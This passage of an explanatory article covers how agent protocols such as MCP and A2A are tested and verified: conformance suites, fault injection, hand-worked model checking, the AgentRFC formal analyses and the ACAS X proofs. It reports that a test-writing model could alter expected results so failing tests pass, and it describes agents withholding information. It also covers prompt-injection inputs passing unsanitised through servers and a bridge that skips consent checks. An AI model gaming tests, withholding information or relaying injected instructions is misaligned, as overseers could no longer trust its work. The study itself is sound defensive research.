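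A lost reply is harder to handle. Under the July release, a broken connection loses the request in progress, and the client must send it again as a new request, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The specification doesn't define how the server should recognise the repeat, so the tool's designer has to prevent the double booking described in the first section, for example by adding an argument for the customer's order number.

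Specifications can also contradict themselves. Three earlier versions of MCP listed invalid arguments under protocol errors and invalid input data under tool execution errors, so a developer could have reported a badly typed date as either. The software development kits (SDKs), which are libraries for building clients and servers, differed on this. The Ruby SDK reported such mistakes as protocol errors, while the TypeScript SDK reported them as tool execution errors. The difference matters because a client is more likely to pass a tool execution error to the model, and a model that never receives the explanation can't correct the date. The current version lists input validation under tool execution errors.

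### What a message commits its sender to

Suppose the courier's agent marks the customer's task as completed. The courier's developers think of the task as arranging a delivery, so it is complete once a driver is scheduled. The shopping agent's developers think of the task as delivering a table, so their agent tells the customer that the table has arrived and releases her payment. Both agents have parsed the message correctly and use the "completed" state as A2A defines it, but their developers made different assumptions about what the courier had undertaken to do, and therefore about whether it has done it.

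A format check could not reveal this, because the message has the right fields in the right places and "completed" is a permitted value. The disagreement is about the task itself, which the shopping agent described in free text. If the courier never comes, the customer will say that the firm took payment for nothing, and the firm can point to a trace in which its agent did everything the protocol required.

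A milder version of the problem occurred in MCP. pgEdge's *MCP Spec Compliance* reports that every version of the database company's server shipped before the fix answered requests for a nonexistent document with a success message whose text described an error. A language model might have inferred from the text that the document didn't exist, but an ordinary program would have treated the response as a success and continued. The company found the fault during other work, and the server now returns a proper error.

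Schemas help with some of this. The courier's designers could define a result with separate fields for "booked", "collected" and "delivered", and under MCP a server that publishes such a schema must return data that conforms to it. The fields would remove the confusion over "completed", but someone still has to specify when the customer's payment is due and who pays if the table arrives broken. Chopra and colleagues include such commitments, with deadlines, in the protocol itself, while MCP and A2A leave them to the companies.

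### From a requirement to a verdict

A conformance test checks whether a program does what a particular sentence in the specification requires. A2A's rule about late cancellations is a useful example for following the steps.

The specification defines TaskNotCancelableError for attempts to cancel a task that isn't in a cancelable state. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* describes the operation as cancelling a task in progress. The tester turns this into a statement with one trigger and one visible outcome: if a client sends CancelTask for a completed task, the agent returns TaskNotCancelableError. This takes some interpretation, because the tester has inferred that a completed task isn't cancelable from the fact that "completed" is a terminal state. Trying to cancel a task that never existed produces a different error and needs a separate test.

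Next, the tester writes a program that requests something simple, such as a price quotation, and waits until the task reaches "completed". The program then sends CancelTask with that task's identifier, and the agent should return the error. A careful tester also has the program retrieve the task afterwards to check that its state is still "completed", because an agent could return the right error but change its records anyway.

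The tester runs the test through each interface the agent offers, since the same error takes a different form in each. The agent passes if it returns the error and leaves the state unchanged. It fails if it returns the task marked "canceled", or if it replies in free text that the quotation has already gone out. A person would accept that reply, but a program checking for the error would not detect the refusal.

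Some tests never reach the step they are meant to check. For example, the agent might respond to the request for a quotation by asking how heavy the table is. The task then enters "input required", and the tester never reaches the cancellation step. The agent has done nothing wrong, so the tester should record the result as inconclusive and find a more reliable way to set up the test.

Language models make this more common because their replies vary. The official kits run against small purpose-built programs that always respond the same way, so the verdicts are repeatable, but they apply only to the SDK and the test program. An agent a company builds on the same SDK could still misuse it, for instance by marking tasks as completed too early.

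Tests can also have faults, and a wrong expected result is particularly hard to notice. In February 2026, kaigritun (2026) proposed a correction to MCP's TypeScript SDK, which answered calls to nonexistent tools with an ordinary result marked as an error, although the specification requires a protocol error. The SDK had been passing its existing test for this situation because the test checked for the same incorrect response. The proposal changed both the code and the test.

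### The official test suites

Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework* tests clients by acting as a server and tests servers by acting as a client. Each scenario contains several separate checks.

Until recently, tests for the Model Context Protocol could fall behind its specification. SDK developers worked from the English text, and tests written later sometimes showed that two supposedly compliant SDKs behaved differently. *Conformance Tests Required for Final SEPs* now requires a test for any change to the protocol that another program could observe, before the change becomes final. The people proposing the change must also supply a file that lists every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT, with either the check that covers it or the reason there isn't one. MAY rules need no entry. A program that breaks a MUST or MUST NOT fails the check, and one that breaks a SHOULD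 or SHOULD NOT gets a warning.

The file is probably most valuable for making omissions visible. A reader can see that a proposal has ten requirements and tests for only two of them. But the rule doesn't apply to changes that were final before it took effect, and it allows developers to exclude anything that other programs can't observe, such as what a client shows its user. The suite is poorly suited to testing the recommendation that a person should be able to refuse a tool call, because breaking it would produce only a warning, and a test program exchanging messages with the client couldn't detect whether anybody had been asked.

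If a test and the specification disagree, the specification prevails. Developers who think a test is wrong can dispute it, and maintainers set the test aside until they resolve the dispute. Writing tests also improves the specification, because writers who have to state an expected result find the places where the wording allows more than one.

Passing the tests matters most for MCP's own SDKs, which the project sorts into three tiers. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* requires a pass rate of 100 per cent for the first tier and 80 per cent for the second, and sets no minimum for the third. An SDK that fails any test continuously for four weeks can lose its place in the first tier. The pass rate covers only applicable tests and leaves out experimental features, disputed tests and tests that maintainers have marked as pending, so an SDK can score 100 per cent and still have untested parts.

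Model Context Protocol's *MCP Java SDK Conformance Test Validation Results* shows what a conformance report can contain. The SDK passed all 40 server tests, but only three of the four client scenarios and nine of their ten checks. It passed 196 authorisation checks and failed none, though a warning kept one scenario from fully passing.

These rules apply to SDKs and don't require the maker of an ordinary server or client to pass any tests before calling it compatible with MCP. Any developer may run the suite and publish the results, and some do so carefully. *Conformance evidence*, a record from one independent project, gives the exact version of the suite and the date of the run, 26 August 2026. It presents the results as evidence, not certification.

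A2A has a similar suite, called a Technology Compatibility Kit. The A2A project describes a version for release 0.3.0 that separates mandatory from optional requirements and tests the optional features that the agent card advertises. The kit then places the agent at one of four levels of compliance to help people decide whether to deploy it. Developers have since started on a version for 1.0. Instructions that SkillsMP reproduces recommend running the MUST tests before the full set, because failures there block everything else. The resulting report lists each requirement with its status and any errors. Like MCP, the A2A project appears not to require a product to pass the tests before its maker calls it compatible.

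A buyer who reads "supports A2A" in a brochure should therefore ask for the test report, the version of the test kit and a list of the tests that didn't run.

Both projects also arrange for separately built programs to meet. A2A's *ITK* (2026), an integration test kit from May 2026, checks whether different SDKs and different versions of them work together. MCP will have its leading SDKs ready in test versions about six weeks before each release, so that developers can try them with the clients and servers they already run. This is the kind of testing that would have exposed the disagreement between the Ruby and TypeScript SDKs. (The next section covers AgentRFC, which looks for faults in the rules of these protocols.)

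### Tests written by a language model

Extracting requirements and writing tests by hand is slow, and older network protocols have specifications hundreds of pages long. iPanda, a system published in July 2025, gives most of this work to a language model. iPanda searches a specification for keywords that signal requirements and drafts a test case for each. It then retrieves the relevant parts of the program under test so that the model can write test code that calls the right functions. If the code doesn't run, iPanda returns the error to the model for another attempt. Finally, it runs the tests and assesses whether the program conforms to the specification.

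iPanda's developers report that it succeeded at generating test code on the first attempt 4.7 to 10.8 times as often as a language model alone, depending on the protocol and the model. Much of the improvement plausibly comes from showing the model the program, since a model that has to guess function names will produce code that doesn't run.

A test that runs can still have the wrong expected result, though, as the old TypeScript test did. A model that misreads a requirement could write a test that fails good programs and passes bad ones. Repeated correction is also risky if the model can change the expected result as well as the code, because the easiest way to repair a failing test is to change the expected result to match what the program does. Someone should compare each expected result with the sentence it came from, which is still much quicker than writing the test. Searching for keywords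 also can't find a requirement that is missing from the text, such as what to do about a repeated booking.

### Injecting faults

Most conformance tests send messages over a working connection. Fault injection means deliberately causing the problems that a real network, a crashed program or a faulty partner would cause, and observing what happens. The usual method is to place a small program between the two parties to delay, duplicate, drop or alter their messages.

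The most useful fault to test in the delivery case is a lost reply. The tester lets the booking reach the courier's server but discards the confirmation on its way back. The client sends the request again, as MCP requires. The tester then counts the bookings in the courier's records to check that only one van will come. Counting messages would not reveal a duplicate booking, because even a correct exchange contains two requests.

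The client can't distinguish a lost request from a lost reply, because no reply arrives in either case. If the request was lost, the courier has no booking, and a client that treats the first attempt as successful will leave the customer waiting. The tester should run both cases and check that the client ends up with one booking each time.

The tester can also resend a message that has already arrived. Sending the same cancellation twice should leave the delivery cancelled. The second request may well produce an error, because the task has already reached a terminal state, but the shopping agent should not take this to mean that the cancellation failed. A language model could easily make that mistake and tell the customer to expect her table, so the tester needs to check what the agent tells the customer as well as the protocol messages.

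Under MCP's guidance, a server should give the model the period for which an identifier remains valid, for example in the description of the tool that creates it. A tester can delay a call until just after the identifier expires. The server should then return a tool execution error stating that the identifier has expired, so that the model can create a new one. If the error is vague, the model might keep repeating the same call.

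Testers send malformed messages to check that a program refuses them safely. If a tester removes the delivery date from a booking request, the courier's server should return an error and make no booking. Clients need these tests too. A server can specify, in a tool's definition, values for the client to copy into the header of a web request. If that part of the definition breaks the protocol's rules, a client that connects over the web must drop the tool and keep the others. The tester can put one bad definition in a list of ten tools and check that the client still offers the other nine.

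The July release of MCP makes another test necessary. Each request is now self-contained, so a company can run many copies of its server and let any of them handle the next request. A server that still keeps bookings in its own memory would work with one copy but fail with two. To catch this, the tester should create a booking through one copy and cancel it through another.

Faults that depend on the order of events inside a program are the hardest to produce. Suppose the courier's agent handles a cancellation by checking that the task is still in progress and then marking it as canceled. These two steps might take a thousandth of a second, but the driver records the delivery between them. The agent has already made its check, so it marks the task as canceled, and the customer gets both a table and a refund.

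Ordinary testing would rarely hit this interval. To force the order, the tester adds a pause to the agent's code between the check and the change, records the delivery during the pause, and then lets the agent continue. Either the cancellation takes effect and the driver learns of it in time to keep the table in the van, or the delivery stands and the shopping agent gets TaskNotCancelableError. The test should accept both outcomes and fail only if the two sides' records disagree. If another company built the courier's agent, the tester can't add a pause and can only control when messages arrive, so it's much better for each company to run this test on its own code.

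Agents can also fail outright in the middle of a job, and the choice of protocol may affect how well a group of them recovers. ProtocolBench, a benchmark from October 2025, compared four protocols for communication between agents: A2A, the Agent Communication Protocol, the Agent Network Protocol and Agora. It ran teams of agents on four tasks. In one, the agents answered questions from GAIA, a set of problems that require looking things up and reasoning over several steps. Another tested privacy and security, a third had the agents work through a queue of requests, and the fourth, called Fail-Storm Recovery, made agents fail while the team was working.

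On the queue, total completion time varied by up to 36.5 per cent between protocols, and the average delay per request differed by 3.48 seconds. Recovery from failures differed too. The developers built a program that chooses a protocol to suit each task, and report that it cut recovery time by up to 18.1 per cent compared with the best single protocol.

These figures are good evidence that switching protocols can change how a system performs, but weaker evidence about the protocols' rules. Each protocol had to run as actual software, so a slow library or an inefficient connection to the agents would hurt its results as much as a poor rule would. The benchmark also predates version 1.0 of A2A and doesn't include MCP, so a team choosing between protocols today would do better to rerun the tasks with current software than to rely on the published ranking.

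## Checking a protocol for faults before it is used

The tester in the previous section made a cancellation collide with a delivery by pausing the courier's software between two steps. That required working software and a good guess about where the fault lay. In model checking, which requires neither, an engineer writes a simplified model of the protocol's rules, then searches every state the model can reach for one that breaks a stated property. Computers do this for large models, but a small one can be searched by hand on a single page.

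### A cancellation worked by hand

Suppose a requester, such as the shopping agent, has given a job to a worker, such as the courier's agent. The network may be slow, but it delivers every message. The first version of the protocol has four rules:

- While waiting, the requester may send "cancel". It immediately records the job as cancelled.
- While working, the worker may finish. It records the job as completed and sends "done".
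- If "cancel" arrives while the worker is still working, the worker stops and records the job as cancelled. If it arrives later, the worker ignores it.
- If "done" arrives while the requester is still waiting, the requester records the job as completed. If it arrives later, the requester ignores it.

Each rule looks sensible on its own. A state of the whole system consists of the requester's record, the worker's record and the messages in transit. Starting from state 1 and applying every rule that fits until no new states appear gives nine states.

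| State | Requester | Worker | Messages on their way | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waiting | Working | None | 2, 3 |
| 2 | Cancelled | Working | "Cancel" | 4, 5 |
| 3 | Waiting | Completed | "Done" | 5, 6 |
| 4 | Cancelled | Cancelled | None | End |
| 5 | Cancelled | Completed | "Cancel" and "done" | 7, 8 |
| 6 | Completed | Completed | None | End |
| 7 | Cancelled | Completed | "Done" | 9 |
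| 8 | Cancelled | Completed | "Cancel" | 9 |
| 9 | Cancelled | Completed | None | End |

The system can end in three states. The two sides agree in states 4 and 6, but in state 9 the requester has recorded "cancelled" and the worker "completed", so the customer expects a refund and the courier expects payment. The disagreement begins in state 5, two steps from the start, when the requester has cancelled and the worker finishes before the cancellation message arrives. Each side then ignores the message reporting what the other did.

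To fix this, the requester must not record a cancellation until the worker confirms it. In the second version, the requester sends "cancel", marks the job as "cancelling" and waits for the worker's final status. The worker sends "stopped" if the cancellation arrived in time and "done" if it didn't, and the requester records whichever it receives.

Repeating the search gives nine states, as before, but only two are end states: one where both sides have recorded "cancelled" and one where both have recorded "completed". The worker can still finish first, but the requester now learns that it did. However, the shopping agent can no longer tell the customer straight away that her order is cancelled, only that it has asked for cancellation. A2A's cancellation works in much the same way, since the courier's agent replies with the task's new state or an error.

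### When messages can be lost

If the model also allows any message to be lost in transit, the repaired version grows from nine states to fourteen, and two of the new states are dead ends. In one, the worker has completed the job but its "done" message was lost, and in the other, the worker has stopped but its "stopped" message was lost. In both, the requester is still cancelling and will wait forever. The safety property still holds because the two sides never have contradictory final records, but the liveness property fails because the requester may never learn the outcome.

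A time limit cannot ensure that the requester records the right outcome. If the requester records "cancelled" after ten minutes of silence but the worker has finished, the disagreement of state 9 returns. Recording "completed" instead would be wrong if the worker had stopped. The requester has received nothing in either case, so no rule based on what it has received can be right in both.

More confirmations don't solve this. The worker could ask the requester to acknowledge the final status, but the acknowledgement might get lost. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. Two armies must attack a city at the same time or be destroyed, and their generals can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes a time but can't be sure the proposal arrived, the second confirms it but can't be sure the confirmation arrived, and so on.

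If a fixed exchange of messages could guarantee a joint attack, it would still do so without the last message to arrive. The sender would attack even if the enemy captured that messenger, because the sender would notice no difference. The receiver must therefore attack without the message too, or the guarantee fails. The same argument removes the message before it, and eventually all of them, which leaves two generals attacking at an agreed time without ever having communicated. Three computer scientists published the first proof in 1975, using gangsters instead of generals.

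The result is narrower than people sometimes take it to be. Over a link that may lose any message, no protocol can guarantee all three of these at once:

- both parties decide after a finite exchange
- their decisions always match
- what they decide depends on what they communicate

A protocol can satisfy any two of the three properties. The repaired cancellation fails the first because the requester may wait for ever, the version with a time limit fails the second, and a protocol that forbids cancellation fails the third.

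The result also does not rule out agreement that is very likely, or that comes eventually. If each attempt to get the status has an independent one in ten chance of failing, five attempts will all fail only once in 100,000 times. A well-designed requester therefore leaves the job marked as "cancelling", keeps asking for the status and alerts a person if no answer comes by a deadline. If it has to act before it gets an answer, its designer must choose which mistake it should risk. For the table, delaying the refund is probably better than refunding a table that is already in the customer's flat.

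### The general method

A model checker needs a set of initial states, a list of permitted steps and an invariant. In the cancellation, the initial state is state 1, the permitted steps are the rules, and the invariant is that the two sides never hold different final records. The program keeps a list of states it has found but not yet examined. It takes the first state on the list, checks the invariant, works out where each permitted step leads and adds any new states to the end. If the list runs out, the invariant holds in every reachable state. If a state breaks the invariant, the program retraces the steps that led there and prints them as a counterexample. Because it examines states in order of their distance from the start, the first counterexample it finds is as short as possible.

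TLA+, a language that Lamport designed after his work on concurrent programs, is a common choice for writing such models, and a program called TLC searches them. A model in TLA+ typically has this form:

Spec ≜ Init ∧ □[Next]<sub>vars</sub>

Init describes the initial states, Next describes the permitted steps, and the square means "always". The brackets also allow steps in which nothing changes, so a run in which both agents do nothing forever satisfies the formula. Doing nothing can't break an invariant, but checking liveness requires an added assumption that the parties keep acting.

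The number of states grows quickly with the number of copies running at once. Three independent copies of the cancellation have 729 states between them, and ten have about 3.5 billion. Engineers keep the search manageable by limiting the number of agents, sessions and messages, so a search with three agents can't find a fault that occurs only with four or more. A counterexample from a small model is a real fault in that model, but whether the protocol has it too depends on how faithfully the model translates the protocol's English text.

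### AgentRFC's search of five protocols

In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) applied this method to MCP, A2A and three other agent protocols. Two of the three, the Agent Communication Protocol and ANP, also connect agents. The third, the Agent Client Protocol, connects code editors to coding agents.

For each protocol, the researchers collected the specification, its schemas and examples, and the reference software. They extracted every clause that affected behaviour, safety or authority, and labelled it with its source, the party it applied to and its strength (MUST, SHOULD, MAY or unspecified). For MCP, they extracted 37 clauses from eight documents. If two sources disagreed, they followed the more authoritative one where possible and recorded the conflict as an ambiguity.

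The clauses were then converted into TLA+ models with three kinds of step: steps the protocol permits, events in the environment (such as a credential expiring), and actions by an attacker. A reader of a counterexample can therefore see whether the failure needs an attacker or can happen in ordinary use.

*AgentRFC* tests the models against eleven principles, eight for security and three for completeness.

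| Principle | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Identity verifiability | No action succeeds for a party without a verified identity |
| Capability attestation | A list of tools or skills is cryptographically tied to the agent that declares it |
| Delegation monotonicity | No agent passes on more authority than it has |
| Prompt integrity | Outside content cannot change the instructions that govern the model |
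| Consent explicitness | The user agrees before any sensitive operation |
| Audit completeness | Every operation leaves a record |
| Fail-secure defaults | After an error, the system takes the most restrictive course |
| Credential and registry integrity | Credentials stop working when the session closes |
| Wire format integrity | Every message has a defined structure and a valid type |
| Session lifecycle | The rules cover every state of a session, including suspension and recovery |
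| Composition safety | Security properties survive when protocols are joined |

Each principle becomes an invariant. For audit completeness, the number of audit records must never fall below the number of messages. For delegation, the authority that agent A gives to agent B must be a subset of A's own. The researchers ran a separate search for each invariant because TLC stops at the first violation it finds.

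Zheng and Zhang checked five protocols against eleven principles and report violations in 33 of the 55 combinations. They also turned counterexamples into tests of real software. An adapter translates each step of a counterexample into a call to the software, and the test checks whether the software ends up in the forbidden state. They ran 42 tests on the reference SDKs of two protocols and on official servers. The preprint reports that these tests confirmed violations in working software, but it doesn't give the number.

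### How joining two protocols can lose a consent check

The researchers built five further models in which a bridge, a program that passes messages between agents or servers, connects two protocols or two systems that use the same protocol. They checked 21 invariants on these models and found violations of 20. The remaining invariant, which concerned the separation of domains when agents delegate work across organisations, held because of how the researchers had built the model.

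One of the failures involves consent. Suppose the shopping agent uses a tool protocol that requires the customer to approve every payment. The courier firm's agents pass jobs to each other under a second protocol, which has no message for consent. A bridge lets the shopping agent use both. The shopping agent sends a booking through the bridge as a job, and the agent that receives it pays without asking the customer.

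In a model of the tool protocol alone, every payment requires her approval, so the invariant "no payment without consent" holds. A model of the second protocol has no variable for consent, so an engineer checking it separately would have no reason to look for the problem. Only the joined model contains the step in which a request passes from the first protocol to the second before she approves it and arrives as an ordinary job. Zheng and Zhang call this a confused deputy, a standard term for a program that uses its own authority on behalf of somebody who lacks it.

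One repair is to make the bridge carry a record of the customer's consent and refuse any payment without one. The changed protocol then needs another search for faults. If the record shows only that she agreed, the bridge could use it for a second payment, so the record should include the item and the amount and be valid only once.

Bridges also acted outside the audit trails of both protocols. In the model of chained tool servers, where one server passes requests to another, all five invariants failed. The client trusted the second server only because it trusted the first, and it could not check that chain of trust.

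Much of the 20 out of 21 figure was predictable. No protocol in the study specifies security rules for bridges, so a model that lets a bridge move information without restriction will break almost any invariant about what a bridge must not do. The Tupolev's crew at Überlingen were in much the same position as such a bridge. The models are more useful for showing which rules are missing and whether a proposed rule would be enough.

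### Broken rules and missing ones

Many of the 33 violations concern principles that Zheng and Zhang wrote themselves. For example, a protocol that never mentions audit records will fail their audit principle without breaking any of its own rules. They acknowledge this and sort the properties they check into four classes: those the protocol requires with a MUST, those it recommends, those only their security principles require, and those they consider necessary for a complete protocol. Only failures in the first class breach the protocol, while failures in the other three are arguments for making it stricter.

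The preprint lists nine properties as examples of this sorting. Only two rest on a MUST, both in MCP, which requires servers to sanitise tool outputs and reject unauthorised requests. Three others are recommendations in MCP. The remaining four, one for MCP, one for A2A and two for ANP, have no basis in the protocols' own text. For example, A2A sets no limits on what an agent may delegate, so an agent that passes on too much authority breaks the researchers' principle but not A2A's rules.

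*AgentRFC* also warrants caution because it is a preprint and withholds its full results and counterexamples until the developers concerned have had time to respond. Its models contain two or three agents. People had to interpret the specifications, and the researchers include a category for counterexamples caused by their own modelling mistakes. The results also apply to particular versions of the protocols. MCP has since removed sessions, so the principle about credentials outliving a session would need rewriting to apply to the current release.

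*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026), a follow-up by a larger team with the same two lead authors, supplies some of the missing detail. It reports 35 findings across the same five protocols and 80 tests of software. By the paper's main count, the team confirmed 12 of the 35 in software. That split is less certain than the total, because one table counts the Agent Client Protocol's failures as appearing only in the model and another lists them as confirmed. The team also joined protocols in eight models and found counterexamples to 30 of 43 security requirements.

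The clearest breach of a protocol's own rule again involves MCP's requirement that servers sanitise the output of tools, which is meant to keep hostile text in a web page or file from reaching a language model that might treat it as an instruction. Zheng and colleagues sent five such texts through the SDK, and all came out unchanged. Because the rule applies to servers, the SDK's developers could reply that the job belongs to whoever builds a server with it. The tests of three official reference servers are harder to dismiss, because the rule does apply to them and all eleven hostile inputs still passed through. It is less clear what would count as compliance, because no filter can reliably separate instructions from information in ordinary prose.

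Some failures found in a protocol's model do not occur in real software. One failure in MCP's model, for example, did not occur in the SDK because the underlying web connection supplied the missing protection. ANP's results also changed considerably between the two papers. In March, it was the least mature of the five protocols, with a minimal message format and vague rules for closing sessions. In June, it passed the checks on format, sessions and identity, and the researchers credited it with the strongest built-in security mechanisms. The March preprint calls it the Agent Negotiation Protocol and describes a white paper, while the June paper calls it the Agent Network Protocol and cites its public repository. Whatever the reason for the change, such verdicts depend heavily on which documents the researchers collect.

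Zheng and colleagues also looked at who was responsible for each security control. In 18 of the 32 gaps they identified, a specification assigned the control to somebody, but the SDK had no mechanism to enforce it. Nobody was responsible for the bridges. They warn against reading their figures as estimates of how often such failures occur, and the figures from March should not be read that way either.

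### Proofs about an aircraft system

The aviation industry had tried a related approach years earlier on ACAS X, the FAA's successor to TCAS. ACAS X chooses its advisories from a huge table of scores. A computer produced the table from a model of how likely two aircraft are to climb, descend or turn, searching for the advice that would best prevent collisions without alerting pilots more than necessary. Nobody could check the table by reading it, which makes ACAS X a useful precedent for systems based on machine learning.

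In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked with the FAA's development team. They aimed to rule out near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so the aircraft have infinitely many possible states and a search can't visit them all. The researchers therefore used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof.

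For each advisory, they defined a safe region. This is a set of relative positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory, in any way it permits, will never have a near mid-air collision. Take an advisory to climb at a rate u, given to a pilot who is currently climbing at a slower rate v. The least the pilot may do is accelerate upwards at a rate a until the aircraft reaches u, then hold it there. After t seconds, the aircraft has gained this much height:

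- h(t) = ½at² + vt, while t is less than (u − v)/a
- h(t) = ut − (u − v)²/2a, from then on

Every other permitted response takes the aircraft at least as high. The other aircraft is therefore in the safe region if, at every moment, it is either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below this path.

The model assumes that the vertical acceleration, a, is a quarter of that of free fall, or about 8 feet per second squared. An aircraft in level flight that receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet a minute (25 feet a second) will then gain 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds. If another aircraft is approaching in level flight at the same height, the advisory is safe as long as that aircraft needs more than 5.6 seconds to come within 500 feet. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before responding, it must need more than 10.6 seconds.

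The proof assumes that the pilot begins to comply within a set time, normally no more than five seconds, and accelerates at least as hard as the model requires. It also assumes that ACAS X knows the exact position and speed of both aircraft, that neither aircraft turns, and that the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed. The proof therefore does not cover encounters where the other aircraft has its own collision avoidance system, because its pilot might react too.

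The Überlingen collision would have broken these assumptions twice, because the Tupolev's crew flew against their advisory and the Boeing's crew responded to their own. The proof also left out the part of ACAS X that most resembles an interaction protocol, which is the adjustments it makes during a flight to coordinate with another equipped aircraft.

After proving the safe regions, Jeannin and colleagues compared them with the advice at every point in the table, almost 649 billion points. They counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advice was outside the safe region but some other advice would have been inside it. With a pilot who took three seconds to respond, 2.3 per cent of the points were counterexamples. The other 97.7 per cent include points where none of the available advice was provably safe.

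In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute towards another that is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. Left alone, they would pass about 1,000 feet apart. The table advises the first pilot not to climb. The pilot levels off, and about 20 seconds later the other aircraft passes within 67 feet vertically. The researchers traced this mainly to poor estimates of when the two aircraft would meet, and the development team began improving the estimates.

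Many of the other counterexamples were less serious, because ACAS X can change its advice every second and would have corrected itself in time. When Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) allowed for one later correction in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, the number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and how hard they assumed the pilot would respond.

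Some of those that remained were genuine traps. In one, both aircraft are descending, and the other aircraft is 300 feet above the pilot's and descending faster. ACAS X tells the pilot to maintain the descent. By the time a second instruction could take effect, it is too late to avoid the other aircraft, either by climbing or by making the strongest descent available. An initial instruction to climb would have worked.

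Jeannin and colleagues describe the comparison as a thorough test of the table, not a verification. Real aircraft are usually between the stored points, where ACAS X blends the scores of the neighbouring points, and the blend can favour advice that none of them would give. The development team had also found one of the unexpected behaviours independently, by simulation. The proof's advantage is that its safe regions don't depend on the table, so engineers can reuse them whenever the table changes.

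Later researchers relaxed some of the assumptions. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer treated the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may manoeuvre independently, even in unhelpful ways. They proved that, from certain positions, the first pilot can always avoid the collision, provided the other aircraft can't out-manoeuvre the first pilot's. In *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics*, Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues presented the proved conditions that engineers used to evaluate the final version of ACAS X.

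This work is time-consuming. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the original proof took people hundreds of hours, although software can now derive some of the geometry automatically.

### A language model's reading of a message

The cancellation model specifies what the worker does when "cancel" arrives, but not how it decides whether a message means "cancel". Suppose the shopping agent writes "hold off on Thursday", meaning that the customer would prefer Friday. The courier's agent takes this as a cancellation, stops the job and sends "stopped", and both sides record "cancelled". The invariant still holds because it compares the two records only with each other, not with what the customer wanted.

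An engineer can try to account for the misreading in the model in two ways, but neither is satisfactory. If they assume the worker always understands correctly, the proof depends on something unproven. If they let the worker take any message to mean anything, the search will immediately find a failure but won't show how often it would happen. Zheng and colleagues model the effects that text can have on a protocol, such as triggering a tool call, but not how the language model gets from the text to those effects.

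*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security in MCP, concludes that formal verification of such systems "remains largely open". Since nobody can fully verify a language model as they would ordinary code, the review suggests verifying the software around the model that limits what its output can do. Jeannin and colleagues had proposed something similar for ACAS X, a separate check that would compare each advisory with the safe regions and replace any that fell outside them.

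For the shopping agent, the envelope could be the filter that Chopra and colleagues describe, with an added rule that blocks any payment the customer hasn't approved. An engineer could prove that no unapproved payment gets past it, whatever the language model writes. But a program has no measurements of what the customer wanted that it could compare directly with a safe region, as it can with the heights and speeds in ACAS X.

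## How teams of language-model agents fail to coordinate

A model checker can establish which messages a protocol allows, but not whether a language model will ask its partner the right question or notice that a job is finished. To learn how often such failures occur, researchers run teams of agents and read the traces. Each agent has its own instructions, and the agents work on a shared task by exchanging messages, mostly in ordinary language.

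### Fourteen kinds of failure

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues examined 1,642 traces from seven open-source systems. Two, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate a software company, with agents in roles such as programmer and tester. HyperAgent repairs bugs in existing code. AppWorld's agents operate mock versions of everyday services such as email and music. The other three (AG2, Magentic-One and OpenManus) handle tasks from school maths to questions that require web searches. The systems' failure rates ranged from 41 to 86.7 per cent, but the tasks differed too much to rank the systems.

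Six experts first read 150 traces, which averaged over 15,000 lines each, and listed the failures they saw. Three annotators then independently labelled five traces at a time, discussed their differences and revised the definitions. After three rounds their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That score comes from a few traces and from people who had just settled their disagreements together, so a newcomer using the same definitions would probably agree with them less. OpenAI's o1, a language model, labelled the full collection, and its agreement with the experts was 0.77.

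The table gives the shares from the latest version of the paper. System design accounts for about 44 per cent of the failures, misalignment between agents for 32 per cent and checking for 24 per cent. Older figures of about 42, 37 and 21 per cent, based on a smaller set of traces, still appear in work such as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

| Group | Failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
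| System design | Repeating steps already done | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Departing from the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing recent conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Departing from an assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents | Acting differently from one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Guessing instead of asking | 6.8% |
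| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Checking the work | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Ending too early | 6.2% |

In one AG2 trace, a team of agents didn't recognise when to stop. Their maths problem was about making bows from ribbon, but it didn't say how much ribbon there was. The assistant correctly replied that the problem couldn't be solved. Its partner told it to continue and to put the answer in a box. The assistant explained again, and its partner repeated the instruction. The instructions specified how to give an answer but not how to report that there wasn't one, so the assistant had no recognised way to finish.

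A HyperAgent trace illustrates the largest failure in the second group. One agent, the Navigator, searches the code and reports to another, the Planner. While investigating a bug in a code-checking tool, the Navigator found the cause and wrote a fix. It told the Planner the right file and function but left out the fix, and the Planner then proposed investigating how the error handling might change. Cemri and colleagues label this a mismatch between reasoning and action, but they label another trace, in which the Navigator also left out a possible solution, as withholding information. The first label accounts for 13.2 per cent of failures and the second for 0.85 per cent. Because similar behaviour received different labels, I would trust the group totals more than the shares of neighbouring failures.

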